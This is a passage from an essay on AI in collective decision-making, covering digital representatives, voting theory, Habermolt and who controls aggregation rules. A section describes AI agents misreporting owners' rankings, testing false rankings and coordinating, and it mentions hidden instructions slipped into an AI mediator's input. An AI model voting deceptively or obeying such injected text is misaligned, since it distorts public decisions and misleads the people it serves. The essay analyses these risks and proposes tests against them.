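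Gudiño and colleagues compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always pick Lula's proposals and people on the right always pick Bolsonaro's. They tested six models on four kinds of choice, defined by the person's side and the side of the proposal chosen, and the models beat the rule in 21 of the 24 comparisons. The three exceptions all involved left-leaning participants choosing a Bolsonaro policy. The models also predicted 65 to 77 per cent of choices between two proposals from the same programme, for which the bundle rule makes no prediction.

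These results show that party loyalty is a poor guide to people's priorities, but they are weaker evidence that the models captured individual preferences. In this test a model received only a few demographic facts about each new person, so two people with the same profile would have the same representative. The bundle rule also ignores how popular a proposal is in general, so a model could beat it partly by learning which proposals most participants like. A better comparison would be a rule that always picks the more popular of the two proposals.

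The population-level result fits this reading. The researchers measured each proposal's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won, and tested how well a small sample could reproduce the win rates among all 267 participants. A sample of 5 per cent, about 13 people, explained roughly 30 per cent of the variation. When a model trained on the same sample added predicted choices for some of the missing people, the figure rose to about 75 per cent. With a 25 per cent sample, the predictions added 7 to 10 percentage points. Changing the demographic facts given to the model made little difference, as one would expect if it had mainly learned what people in general prefer.

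That is still useful to someone with a small survey. But a win rate is close to a Borda score, so adding or removing proposals can change the order of the others. The "population" here is also just the 267 volunteers, because the researchers had no data for estimating what Brazilians as a whole want.

Gudiño and colleagues distinguish their proposal from a single AI politician that takes input from everyone. Voters have not shown much enthusiasm for such a politician. In Tama City, near Tokyo, an "AI Mayor" received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022.

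### How well models predict individuals

A richer description of each person should make their digital representative more accurate. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a normalized accuracy on a general social survey of 0.74 for agents built from demographics alone, 0.83 for agents built from interviews, and 0.86 for agents built from both interviews and survey answers. Normalizing accounts for people not always repeating their own answers two weeks later.

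Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the model's predictions with the person's answers in 19 new studies. They scored accuracy by the average distance between the two answers, and also measured how well the predictions tracked differences between people:

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
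|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A model with no information about the person nearly matches the seemingly good results in the first column. The correlations were even lower on political questions. Predictions tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views.

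Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a model can predict people's answers accurately without capturing how individuals differ. Most answers lie fairly near the average answer to the same question, so predicting the average for everyone gives small errors. This rule was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets they examined. They also measured how much of each person's difference from the average was stable, using a survey that had asked people the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61 per cent of the variation was stable, and most of that was specific to particular questions. The model recovered around a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent.

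The model did better on policy questions, where it recovered about a quarter. There is room for improvement, because the tests used older models than the best available now, and a simple statistical method trained on other people's answers extracted two to three times as much from the same records. But even that method left most of the stable differences unexplained, which suggests that people's past answers on other subjects may not contain everything a representative needs.

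This kind of error could make collective decisions look easier than they are. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 94 per cent of the outcomes. An electorate of such similar agents would tend to show larger majorities and fewer cycles than the real one.

A choice between two candidates is easier to predict. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had two models predict how respondents to American election surveys had voted for president. For 2020, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted about 85 per cent of the votes correctly, and its estimate of the overall Democratic share was only 3 points off. But it put the Democratic share among men more than 10 points too low and the share among women 3.5 points too high, so the predicted gap between the sexes was about three times the real one. Both models put the share among Native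 American voters nearly 14 points too high, though the survey included only 89 of them.

Asking the same model again doesn't help, since Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99 per cent of voters. Leaving gender out of the profile reduced the largest gender error by 42 per cent for Claude and 22 per cent for Llama, without significantly reducing accuracy. But leaving race out increased the average racial error by about 40 per cent. Instructing Claude not to under-represent the voter's racial community doubled its error for Native American voters. Whoever decides what information the agent receives about the voter can therefore move a group's vote by several points.

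Models predict votes much less accurately when ballots have many options. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, found that simulated voters matched real ones 84.5 per cent of the time in American elections, but only 28 per cent in a survey about city projects in Aarau, Switzerland, and under 6 per cent in the actual vote on them. The winning projects in the simulated and real votes matched more closely than the individual ballots did, especially under rules that share the budget in proportion to support. The models' expressed preferences also changed with the ballot format much more often than people's did.

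Prediction errors also affect which voting rule to choose. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) proved in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* that the Borda count is likely to give the same result on noisy predictions as on true preferences. Rules that always follow a consistent majority order, such as the Schulze method, lack this robustness. However, the Borda count handles added alternatives poorly. No rule can be expected to correct an error that all of a group's agents share.

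### What counts as a good representative

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, consider an agent a good representative if putting it in the person's place leaves the expected value of the outcome to the participants unchanged. This must hold for every mechanism in a given set, where a mechanism is the procedure that uses the agent's contributions. The agent may therefore not need to copy everything its owner would say, or use the same wording.

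The set of mechanisms matters because an agent tested with one voting rule may fail with another. Suppose the four voters who rank C, A, B have agents that know their first choice but report C, B, A. Under plurality, these agents represent their voters perfectly, because only first places count. Under the Borda count, B gains four points and overtakes C.

Jarrett and colleagues tested the definition on data from the Habermas Machine. They trained models to write the critique a participant would have written of a draft group statement, but kept the participants' original opinions. One participant had worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people out of the country. The smaller trained model approved of the draft, while the larger one raised the participant's objection.

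When critiques from trained models replaced the real ones, the revised group statements had almost the same predicted value to the participants, but these predictions came from a reward model, and nobody asked the participants. Replacing only one person's critique changed little even when the substitute was poor, probably because the mediator tends to ignore outliers. This exposes a weakness in the definition, since a bad representative passes the test whenever the mechanism would have ignored the person it represents. Jarrett and colleagues intend their agents for simulations that help design better procedures, and do not advocate using them in place of people.

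### Habermolt

The public website Habermolt lets agents take part in discussions in their users' absence. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent interviews its user, stores what it learns in a text file, and then joins discussions by itself at regular intervals. It writes an opinion, may propose a group statement, and ranks all the statements. The Schulze method picks the winner. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, which had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions.

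The opinions that agents wrote by themselves were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 versus 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. Agents with longer files on their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

Users can correct anything their agent has written. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* presents this as an advantage over digital twins, which give the people they model no further say in how they are represented. But only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion. Correcting the stored file also doesn't change the agent's earlier contributions, so an active agent can leave its user with many old mistakes to find.

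Habermolt has an unusual way of handling new statements. Until an agent gets round to judging one, the site places it in the middle of that agent's ranking. This sounds neutral, but it can change the winner. Suppose 13 agents have ranked statements P, Q, R and W when somebody adds X:

| Number of agents | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | W, P, Q, R | W, P, X, Q, R |
| 3 | Q, R, W, P | Q, R, X, W, P |
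| 3 | P, R, W, Q | P, R, X, W, Q |
| 3 | P, Q, W, R | P, Q, X, W, R |

W initially beats each of the others by 7 to 6 and wins. X is then added and beats W by 9 to 4, because nine agents had W in the lower half of their rankings. P beats X by 10 to 3. The Schulze method now elects P, because the path from P through X to W is stronger than W's direct victory over P. The winner changes even though no agent has judged X or changed its ranking of P and W.

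### A perfect profile

Better models may correct many of the errors in these systems. Suppose they correct all of them, so that every citizen has an agent that predicts exactly how they would rank any set of alternatives. The agents of the 23 voters would then submit the same rankings as before, and each of the three alternatives would still win under a different voting rule.

Arrow's theorem assumes that the profile of preferences is correct. A perfect representative supplies exactly that profile, so the theorem applies to perfect agents just as it does to people. An agent that meets Jarrett and colleagues' definition leaves every outcome unchanged, including whatever was arbitrary about it. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) argues that even faithful agents need a decision rule, and that the losers need a reason to accept its results. It adds that such systems treat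 preferences as fixed, while people who argue with each other sometimes change their minds.

Some decisions avoid the theorem because they have only two options. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing AI representatives on the votes that investment funds cast for their investors. Few investors vote themselves, and only 2 per cent of those eligible joined a pilot at the fund manager Vanguard. Shareholders usually accept or reject one proposal at a time, so a single vote cannot produce a majority cycle. A fund could also divide its votes in proportion to its investors' predicted views instead of casting them all one way. Shareholder voting seems a sensible place to start, although somebody still decides which proposals reach the ballot.

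### When agents vote strategically

The agents described so far report their owners' true rankings, but an agent that aims only to get its owner a good result might misreport them. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any rule that picks a single winner from strict rankings sometimes rewards a voter for submitting a false ranking, unless fewer than three alternatives can win or the winner is always one particular voter's favourite among those that can.

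One proof connects to Arrow's theorem. Suppose x wins under a voting rule where no voter can gain by submitting a false ranking. If one voter submits a new ranking in which everything that was below x is still below it, x must still win. To see why, suppose y won instead. If y is below x in the new ranking, a voter who really held that ranking would gain by submitting the old one. If y is above x in the new ranking, it was also above x in the old one, so a voter who really held the old ranking would gain by submitting the new one.

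Such a rule can be turned into a collective ranking. To compare x and y, we move both to the top of every ballot without changing their order, and see which one wins. By the previous step, the order of the options below them doesn't affect the result, so the comparison satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. The comparisons also respect unanimous preferences and never form a cycle. Arrow's theorem then implies that one voter dictates the ranking, and that voter also dictates the winner.

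With the 23 voters, for example, the Schulze method elects B when everyone reports honestly. B is the last choice of the four voters who rank C, A, B. If those four report A, C, B instead, A has 12 of the 23 first places, so it beats both rivals and wins. The four prefer A to B, so they gain by misreporting. If only one or two of them switched, B would still win, and if three did, A and B would tie. Depending on how the tie is broken, either the third or the fourth voter to switch changes the winner single-handedly.

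People seldom manage this in real elections. The four would have to know how the others are voting, work out the right false ranking, find one another and all keep their word. Elections were protected partly by the complexity of the calculation, which AI can overcome, but more by voters not knowing one another's rankings and being unable to coordinate. Three alternatives can be ranked in only six ways and 16 in about 21 trillion, but computer scientists have found fast ways to calculate successful false rankings under the Schulze method.

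Digital representatives could weaken both. One company might run thousands of agents and know all their rankings. On Habermolt, agents can read every opinion in a discussion. The site also shows how agents have ranked the statements and recalculates the winner after any edit. An agent could try a false ranking, look at the result and change it back.

If some agents vote strategically, others have reason to respond. The nine voters who rank B, C, A would get their last choice if the four succeeded. If their agents expect this, they can report C, B, A, which makes C the winner. The four now have their favourite and no reason to lie:

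| What the agents do | Winner |
|---|---|
| All report honestly | B |
| The four agents for C, A, B report A, C, B | A |
| The nine agents for B, C, A expect this and report C, B, A, and the others report honestly | C |

The voters' preferences and the voting rule are the same in every row, so the differences in the result come from how far ahead the agents think. On a site with no closing date, the result might never settle, because once C is winning, the nine agents could switch back to B and start the process again.

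Participants may also be able to influence the result without changing the rankings. When an AI mediator reads their contributions, they can write text designed to sway it. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies this weakness and possible defences in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*.

### What a faithful agent should do

Arguably, a loyal agent should use every legal means to help its owner, as a lawyer would. Tactical voting is legal, and many people do it. If an agent reports its owner's preferences honestly while others vote tactically, the owner may get the worst result.

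But strategic agents don't remove the incentive to lie, even for the people they serve. Suppose each citizen gives an agent their true ranking, and the agent calculates the best vote. Together, the agents and the voting rule form a larger rule that turns rankings into a winner. If this larger rule always names a single winner, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it too. Unless it is a dictatorship or can elect at most two alternatives, some citizens will sometimes do better by lying to their own agents. Nobody could then recover the citizens' true rankings from the agents' votes.

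For a system meant to discover what a population wants, honest reporting is therefore the better default. It is also easier to enforce for software than for people. A tester can give an agent the same information about its owner but different counts of how others voted, and see whether its ranking changes. The test should vary only the counts, because an agent might reasonably respond to a good argument in somebody else's opinion but has no such reason to respond to a vote count. Hiding all rankings until voting closes would also help. Where opinions lie along a single line, the designer could have the system choose the middle voter's reported favourite. Nobody gains by lying under that rule, because a false report can only leave the result where it is or move it away from the liar's favourite.

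Requiring an agent to report a ranking honestly doesn't settle which ranking it should report. Political theorists distinguish a delegate, who votes as the people represented would vote, from a trustee, who uses independent judgement. Fulay and colleagues suggest that AI representatives could eventually predict how someone would vote if they had much more time and knowledge. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) gives an idea of how much a delegate's and a trustee's votes can differ. For just over half of the respondents, a language model's voting advice would have matched their views on taxes and spending, immigration and climate change better than their own choice did. The match improved most among people with little formal education or interest in politics. But respondents may have had other reasons for their votes, such as trust in a candidate, and a closer match on three issues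 can't show that the model's choice was better for them.

An agent may also become a trustee by accident. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly when the people they modelled did not, so a twin might vote as a better-informed version of its owner. It is probably safest for the agent to report the vote its owner would cast today and to tell the owner separately when more information might change it, although this takes up some of the time that augmented democracy was supposed to save.

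## Whether the designers are the real principal

An agent that reports its owner's ranking faithfully still passes it to a voting rule that the owner did not choose. Participants in the other systems are in much the same position. The table shows who made the main decisions in each case.

| System | Who chose the participants | Who set the question and the alternatives | Who chose the rule and cut-offs | Who decides what happens to the result |
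|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polis in Bowling Green | The participants, by volunteering | The county's project set the question; residents wrote the ideas and moderators filtered them | Polis's developers | Volunteers, a steering committee and the county's governing body |
| Community Notes | The participants | Users, who pick posts and write notes | X | X's software, automatically |
| Anthropic's public constitution | The organisers, through a survey company | The organisers set the question and wrote 21 statements; participants wrote the rest and the organisers filtered them | Polis's developers chose the score, the organisers the cut-off | Anthropic |
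| OpenAI's collective alignment | OpenAI | OpenAI chose the prompts; language models wrote the answers | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Habermas Machine | Google DeepMind | DeepMind set the questions; its language model wrote the statements | DeepMind | Nobody (an experiment) |
| Generative social choice | The researchers | The researchers set the questions; GPT-4o wrote the statements | The researchers | Nobody (an experiment) |
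| Brazilian digital representatives | The participants | The researchers, using two candidates' programmes | The researchers | Nobody (an experiment) |
| Habermolt | The participants | Users' agents write the statements | The site's developers | Nobody so far |

Participants often write the alternatives, but they do not choose the aggregation rule in any row of the table. Some projects also let the organisers intervene partway through. Lazar and Manuali describe a policy exercise on Remesh, an online discussion platform, in which participants rated one another's ideas and a language model drafted policies from the ideas that caused the least disagreement. The organisers then picked which drafts to keep and chose the experts who refined them, before the public voted on the shortened list.

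### The argument in four premises

A critic could turn the table into an argument that the designers are the real principal, the people whose will the system carries out:

1. Several defensible rules can give different results from the same input.
2. The input does not settle which of these rules is right.
3. The designers choose the rule.
4. Whoever chooses the rule is the principal.

"Rule" has to cover more than the voting method here. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, identifies three decisions that anyone building such a system must make: standing (whose views count), measurement (how the system finds out what those views are), and aggregation (how it combines them).

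Baum illustrates the first two with a self-driving car that has to learn how fast to go. If it learns only from its passengers, everyone else who has to live with the pollution lacks standing. One passenger may be an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. The car will speed if it copies this passenger's driving, and slow down if it follows the passenger's view of how people ought to drive. Measurements can differ widely. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, in which the rates ran from −6 per cent, meaning that later benefits are worth more than immediate ones, to infinity, meaning that the future is worth nothing. For aggregation, Baum's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Those who talked to it most had the most influence, and it soon began posting obscene messages.

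In Baum's view, designers can't leave these decisions to the public, because the result of any consultation depends on how somebody set it up. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

Revel and Pénigaud supply the philosophical side of the argument. They call the collective will indeterminate, by which they mean that it has no form independent of the procedures people use to find it. People may express different preferences in a secret ballot than in a public vote, for example, and neither method has a better claim to reveal the real ones. Rules also disagree when the preferences are fixed. Their example has seven voters and three options, which could be a park, a library and a car park:

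| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Park | Library | Car park |
| 2 | Library | Car park | Park |
| 1 | Car park | Library | Park |

The park wins under plurality and the Schulze method because four of the seven voters prefer it to everything else. The Borda count elects the library by nine points to eight. The proportional veto core also selects the library, since the three voters who rank the park last are enough to block it. The results differ, even without a majority cycle or a mistake by anyone, because the rules reflect different views on whether a bare majority should get its favourite or the group should get something that nobody puts last. The rankings alone cannot determine which view is right.

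Revel and Pénigaud hold that some accounts of the popular will are better than others. A reasonable representation, in their terms, is fallible but has to respond to real changes in what people think. They compare it to a compass, which helps travellers without prescribing a route.

### How much the input leaves open

People's views often leave a designer little room to change the result by choosing the aggregation rule. Baum concedes that aggregation is irrelevant where measurement finds a consensus, and different rules often give the same result even when people are well short of one, as Mackie found for elections. At DeepMind, Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the statements that different welfare functions selected. In Chooi and colleagues' tests with simulated voters, the Schulze method came within about one percentage point of the veto core on average. A designer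 who wanted a particular result would usually have more influence by writing the question than by choosing the voting rule.

But agreement among the voting rules is no reassurance if it results from who was allowed to take part or how their views were measured. Anthropic's organisers admitted only people who said they had read about AI and discussed it. If such people agree on something that the rest of the country rejects, every voting rule will produce the same false consensus.

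Conditions like Arrow's narrow the choice of rule further. Nobody defends a dictatorship, and few would defend a reward model that contradicts a unanimous preference. Test cases can also expose bad rules. Revel and Pénigaud imagine 100 Republicans who all share the same opinions and 100 Democrats who do too, except that one Republican and one Democrat agree with each other on a couple of issues. Suppose a rule scores each statement by its support in whichever party likes it less. An opinion with 1 per cent support in both parties then beats one with 100 per cent in one party and none in the other, so an opinion that only two of the 200 people hold counts as common ground. Most people would reject that rule or at least require a minimum level of support.

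Tests of this kind leave a shortlist of rules. Most theorists' shortlists include both the Schulze method and the Borda count, which give different results for the park and the library. So the premises about defensible rules hold, but designers have real power over aggregation mainly in close cases.

### Rules that nobody chose

Designers do not always choose the rule. Many developers who fit a reward model to people's comparisons end up with something close to a Borda count without having decided to use one. Language models can also apply a rule that nobody gave them. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) tested three models that recommend an option to a group, using sets of preferences on which two rules conflict. When the researchers named the rule, the models picked the correct winner in all 1,500 trials. When nobody specified a rule, the models differed. In one experiment,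 95.5 per cent of GPT's choices fitted the rule labelled ADD, which in this field usually means adding up the members' scores, compared with 59.2 per cent of Qwen's and 43.9 per cent of Claude's. In a second experiment, GPT's share was 55.6 per cent. The models still differed when users explicitly left the decision to them.

A group could therefore get a different answer by switching suppliers, even if no employee of either supplier had ever thought about aggregation. It would be odd to say that the result carries out the supplier's will. The people may not fully be the principal in such a case, but it doesn't follow that the designers are, because part of the result may carry out nobody's will.

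### Choosing a rule and getting one's way

The argument is weakest where it moves from choosing the rule to being the principal. One test is whose change of mind would change the result. A Habermas Machine group's statement would presumably change if all five members came to oppose votes at 16, but it would stay the same if the engineer who picked the Schulze method came to oppose them. Baum grants that consulting society reduces how far designers impose their own views but denies that it can end the imposition. The reduction is worth having, since an engineer who picks a voting rule has much less control than one who writes the answer.

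The designer's control over the result depends heavily on what they know about the votes. Among the 23 voters, plurality elects B, instant runoff elects A and the Borda count elects C. A designer who sees the rankings before choosing among these rules can therefore elect any of the three. If that designer's preference changes from B to C, the result changes with it, so the designer is the principal in the full sense. A designer who must choose the rule without knowing anything about the votes cannot steer the result.

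AI makes it easier for designers to choose a voting rule based on how people will probably vote, while appearing to have chosen it without that knowledge. A designer with digital representatives can estimate the votes, work out the likely winner under each rule, and announce the rule that favors their preferred outcome well before the vote. The estimate might not need much data, as the small samples in the Brazilian experiment showed. Language models also write different statements each time they run, so an operator could run the system repeatedly and publish the statement they prefer. Someone who checked the final count would find nothing wrong. Fixing the rule before any pilot and promising to publish the first run would remove much of the opportunity for such manipulation.

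Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that designers can hide bad motives by choosing a good design. Since several designs are ethically defensible, they can pick the one most likely to give them what they want and justify it on principle, and no one could tell their motive from the design alone.

Some drafters of election laws also had motives of this kind. Baum notes that American parties take positions on statehood for the District of Columbia that coincide with their electoral interests, as they once did over Alaska and Hawaii. Yet few people would call the drafters of an electoral law the principals of every government elected under it, partly because those drafters often lose under their own rules. If choosing the rule were always enough to make someone the principal, no electorate would ever be one. The premise fits a politician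 who redraws a district after studying how each street votes much better than it fits one who helped pass a general law decades ago.

### What still separates these systems from elections

Some AI systems resemble the redrawn district more than the old law, for reasons that have little to do with voting theory. One reason is that participants can't see parts of the process. Anyone can read an electoral law, and in most democracies the parties can watch the count. But members of a Habermas Machine group never see the statements that lose the simulated election, and Polis participants never learn that a moderator rejected theirs. Publishing the code only partly helps. Polis is open source, but the error in how it chose which statements to show lasted more than a year.

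AI systems are also easier to revise than electoral laws. A legislature has to debate a change to an electoral law in front of people who oppose it. A developer can alter a cut-off or a sentence in a prompt in an afternoon, and participants may have no way to tell that this month's consultation used a different rule from last month's.

When OpenAI decides what to do with the public's views on erotica or political persuasion, it is deciding about its own products. Politicians also have a stake in the electoral laws they write, but voters can remove them, and in many countries a court can strike the law down. A participant who thinks that a company's moderators wrongly deleted a proposal can usually appeal only to the company.

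These differences make it harder for outsiders to find out when the designers are the principal, and harder to do anything about it, but they don't show that the designers always are.

### Officials who must carry out the result

The problem becomes more serious if somebody has to obey the system's output. Suppose a mayor promises to adopt whatever statement wins a consultation on an empty site in the town centre. The residents seem to gain, because the mayor can no longer replace their preferences with private ones.

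But the mayor's discretion has moved to whoever runs the system. The mayor used to decide whom to consult, which options were realistic, and whether a narrow result was enough to act on. Now the operator decides which residents to invite, how many statements the language model writes, and what score counts as consensus. Residents can vote out the mayor but not the operator, and the mayor can truthfully say that the system made the decision. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues warn in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* that AI can blur accountability in this way by making it unclear whether a person or a machine had the final say. They mention an airline that tried to escape responsibility for its chatbot's bad advice by treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity.

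Officials also have some discretion after the vote, because a statement in favour of "balanced development" doesn't specify how tall the buildings should be. If the official is a person, residents can ask for an explanation and compare it with what the official said last year. Revel and Pénigaud doubt that people can hold a language model to account in this way, because it can produce plausible reasons for whatever it has done. An AI official would interpret the statement using what it learned in training, so part of the decision would pass to its developer. If one company supplied both the consultation and the AI official, it would influence both what the public appeared to want and what the statement meant in practice.

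Making the official more obedient doesn't solve this problem, because an official who perfectly carries out the system's output also acts on any bias in the question, the sample or the cut-off, and has given up the power to notice that bias and stop.

### Publishing results under several rules

Once a system has collected rankings, its operator can apply every rule that uses rankings with almost no extra work. In the example of the seven voters, a council would learn that the park wins under some respectable rules and the library under others, which is more useful than learning only one winner. Where the rules agree, the operator can publish the results to rebut the charge that the designer picked the winner by picking the rule.

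Low and colleagues made a related comparison for Habermolt, testing ten aggregation methods on ten discussions. Two language models scored the resulting statements on whether the agents would recognise them as their own and whether a policymaker could draft something from them. Someone had to choose the ten methods and the two scoring standards.

An official who receives different winners from different rules may choose the most convenient one. The operator should therefore say beforehand which rule counts, and publish the other results as a check. Comparing rules also shows only the effect of the aggregation method. The choice of whom to consult and how to word the question often matters more, but testing a different choice means running the consultation again, which costs about as much as the first time.

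### Letting the public choose the rule

A more ambitious remedy is to give the designers' decisions to the public. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, describe how an organisation could do this in stages, which they call the Democracy Levels:

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the organisation decides alone |
| 1 | Gives advice, which the organisation interprets as it likes |
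| 2 | Produces a specific decision, which takes effect unless the organisation changes or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Produces a decision that the organisation cannot veto, as long as it is feasible |
| 4 | Starts automatically under agreed conditions, and its decisions bind |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place |

By this standard, Anthropic's public constitution arguably moved the company from level 0 to level 1. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one of the constitution's clauses to train a model that it released. The company could have reached level 2 if it had settled in advance how it would merge, reword and accept or reject the public's statements, since those decisions gave the organisers so much influence.

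The levels measure how much power an organisation has handed over, not whether it has chosen the right people to receive it. Meta's Oversight Board is at level 4 for individual posts, where its decisions are binding, and at level 1 for general policy, where it gives advice, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess quality separately, asking among other things whether participants are representative and well informed. They warn that an organisation that moves up the levels too quickly could bind itself to a badly made decision.

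The public takes over the choice of process only at level 5, and it then needs a rule for choosing the rule, which starts a regress. Suppose the 23 voters have to choose among plurality, instant runoff and the Borda count, knowing that these elect B, A and C respectively. They will rank the rules as they rank the alternatives those rules elect. Whichever of the three rules is used for this vote will therefore select itself. An earlier vote on how to choose the rule would repeat the pattern.

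Some researchers have tried to stop the regress with mathematics. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) proposes choosing among aggregation rules by consistency. Consistency is a sensible standard for many purposes, but a rule that returned the same ranking whatever people said would meet it perfectly. So somebody must first choose consistency as the standard and decide which rules are eligible.

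A better response is to have people choose the rule before they know which alternatives it will favour. The 23 voters could then no longer treat a vote on rules as a vote on A, B and C. They would have to argue about general principles, though they might still disagree, since people who expect to be in a minority have reason to want vetoes.

The regress is also less damaging if participants can later change the rule, because the first designers then have a head start rather than permanent control. Every democracy began with rules that some unrepresentative group wrote, and the men who gave women the vote did not keep control of the electorate afterwards. The ability to change the rule is a good reason to want level 5 for systems that operate for years, even though nobody can set one up with perfect neutrality. In a single consultation, participants have no later chance to change the rule,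 so the designers keep their advantage.

### Showing disagreement instead of one answer

Revel and Pénigaud would rather have AI describe a population's opinions than pick a winner. In their proposal, which they call AI Reflectors, a language model would question people about their views, offer facts and opposing arguments, and then summarise where the group agrees and where its differences can't be reconciled. For the seven voters, it might report that four people want the park most, that three want it least, and that nobody puts the library last. This avoids much of the trouble with consensus statements, because the summary includes both the majority's favourite and the broadly acceptable option.

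However, the proposal could leave no explicit aggregation rule for anyone to question, because Revel and Pénigaud suggest that the model might write its summary directly, without first predicting how much each person would like each statement. They accept this drawback and rate the Reflectors as uninterpretable, the Habermas Machine as somewhat interpretable, and Polis as fully interpretable. But the model still has to combine opinions somehow when it decides which view to put first or whether a view held by eight people out of 100 deserves a sentence. Language models apply different rules when nobody specifies one, so leaving out an explicit rule may only hide the one the model uses.

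Lazar and Manuali are also wary of such summaries, citing evidence that language models capture common points well but tend to miss rare, important ones, such as a warning from the few people whom a policy would seriously harm. Civil servants miss things too, but not all the same things, while a government that uses one model everywhere repeats the same errors. Revel and Pénigaud suggest testing a model by giving it deliberately unbalanced sets of opinions and measuring whether its summaries exaggerate or shrink the majority. A summary could also include the number of people who hold each view and link to their original words.

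### Advice and binding decisions

Revel and Pénigaud mainly recommend keeping the results advisory. They discuss Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a computer called Multivac interviews a single citizen and then decides who will govern. They would object to Multivac even if it captured the public's preferences more fully than an election, because voters can see that they each count equally and that everyone else sees it too. They also worry that people would find it hard to contest the judgement of a machine they believed to be wiser than themselves.

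If the results are only advice, an elected official keeps the discretion that the mayor gave away, and voters know whom to blame. The official can also combine the results with other evidence, including a second consultation that used a different rule. But officials can easily abuse advice by quoting a consultation when it supports them and ignoring it when it doesn't. Revel and Pénigaud list justifying decisions after the fact among the dangerous uses of these tools. Baum similarly worries that designers could use a biased system to claim that they are behaving ethically, much as authoritarian governments hold sham elections to look legitimate.

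Advisory use also protects the public less when a company receives the advice, because discretion then stays with staff, such as OpenAI's, whom the public didn't elect, rather than with an elected official such as a mayor. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for handing over power is strongest when a decision affects third parties, has large consequences and is hard to opt out of. Some rules for widely used chatbots probably meet that description.

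Level 2 may be a reasonable compromise for both kinds of organisation. The result takes effect unless the official or company overrides it under conditions announced beforehand. If they also had to publish their reasons, people could tell whether they had used their discretion and could dispute the decision. The arrangement still depends on the quality of the original consultation, so a government would be unwise to adopt it for a system whose sample or question no outsider has examined.

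### Reasons for the losers to accept the result

Lazar and Manuali would keep language models well away from formal decisions, even if a human official can override them. They worry mainly about the people who lose. Democracies have to settle real conflicts of interests and values, and a majority vote helps because the losers can see how they lost. If a language model writes and scores the statements, the losers can't retrace the steps, and another run might have gone the other way. The losers also have reason to suspect interference, since anyone with a lot at stake could try to slip hidden instructions into the model's input.

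This objection applies to some parts of these systems more than others. The Schulze method is as open to inspection as any voting rule. In the Habermas Machine, the opaque parts write the statements and predict the first rankings, and the members' own votes then decide among the finalists. A designer could rely less on the opaque parts by letting members add statements to the final ballot and by using real votes wherever the number of options allows. The losers could then check the count, though they might still wonder why the model had never written the statement they wanted.

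There is also some evidence that a well-designed system can help losers accept a result. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes an AI interviewer that asked people about their personal experience of a policy issue, and a display that showed these experiences alongside predicted support for the policy. In a randomized experiment with 181 people who all faced decisions they had opposed, those who used the display considered the process more legitimate and understood other people's views better. This partly answers Lazar and Manuali, but people can consider a process legitimate when it isn't, and the same display might also reconcile them to a result that a designer had rigged.

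Lazar and Manuali also argue that the trials were too easy. Participants were more like jurors than like citizens with jobs and money at stake, and almost any method of deliberation looks good under those conditions. This is a fair criticism of most of the experiments, but it fits vTaiwan less well, because taxi drivers and Uber drivers took part, and their livelihoods were at stake. Still, the popular statements there left the main dispute open, so the case only partly answers the objection.

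Lazar and Manuali do support using language models in the informal public sphere, where people discuss politics without making official decisions. Models could help citizens find information, translate it, and discover what other people think and why. Online forums like the ones these projects built could be part of this, as long as nobody treats them as a way to settle disputes. Revel and Pénigaud's position is similar in practice, although they expect more from AI summaries of public opinion.

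### Scattered participants and organised publics

A principal normally has some means of supervising its agent. The people who took part in Anthropic's experiment had no organisation through which they could ask what had happened to their constitution or bargain over the next one. Parties, unions and campaign groups are often slow and partisan, but they last, and their members learn to compromise because they expect to meet again. Parties also accept defeat partly because they expect another chance to win. A consultation that collects opinions from separate individuals and then ends provides none of this, even if it summarises those opinions accurately.

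Aggregating individual preferences may also rest on a mistaken view of where political opinions come from. People often work out what they want by belonging to a group and arguing within it, so much of the politics has already happened before a system collects each person's preferences. When the United States revised its formula for allocating donated kidneys, doctors, patients and donor families argued for about a decade. The result did not please everybody, but people affected by the formula had helped to choose it, whereas none of the participants in the table helped to choose the formula used in their case.

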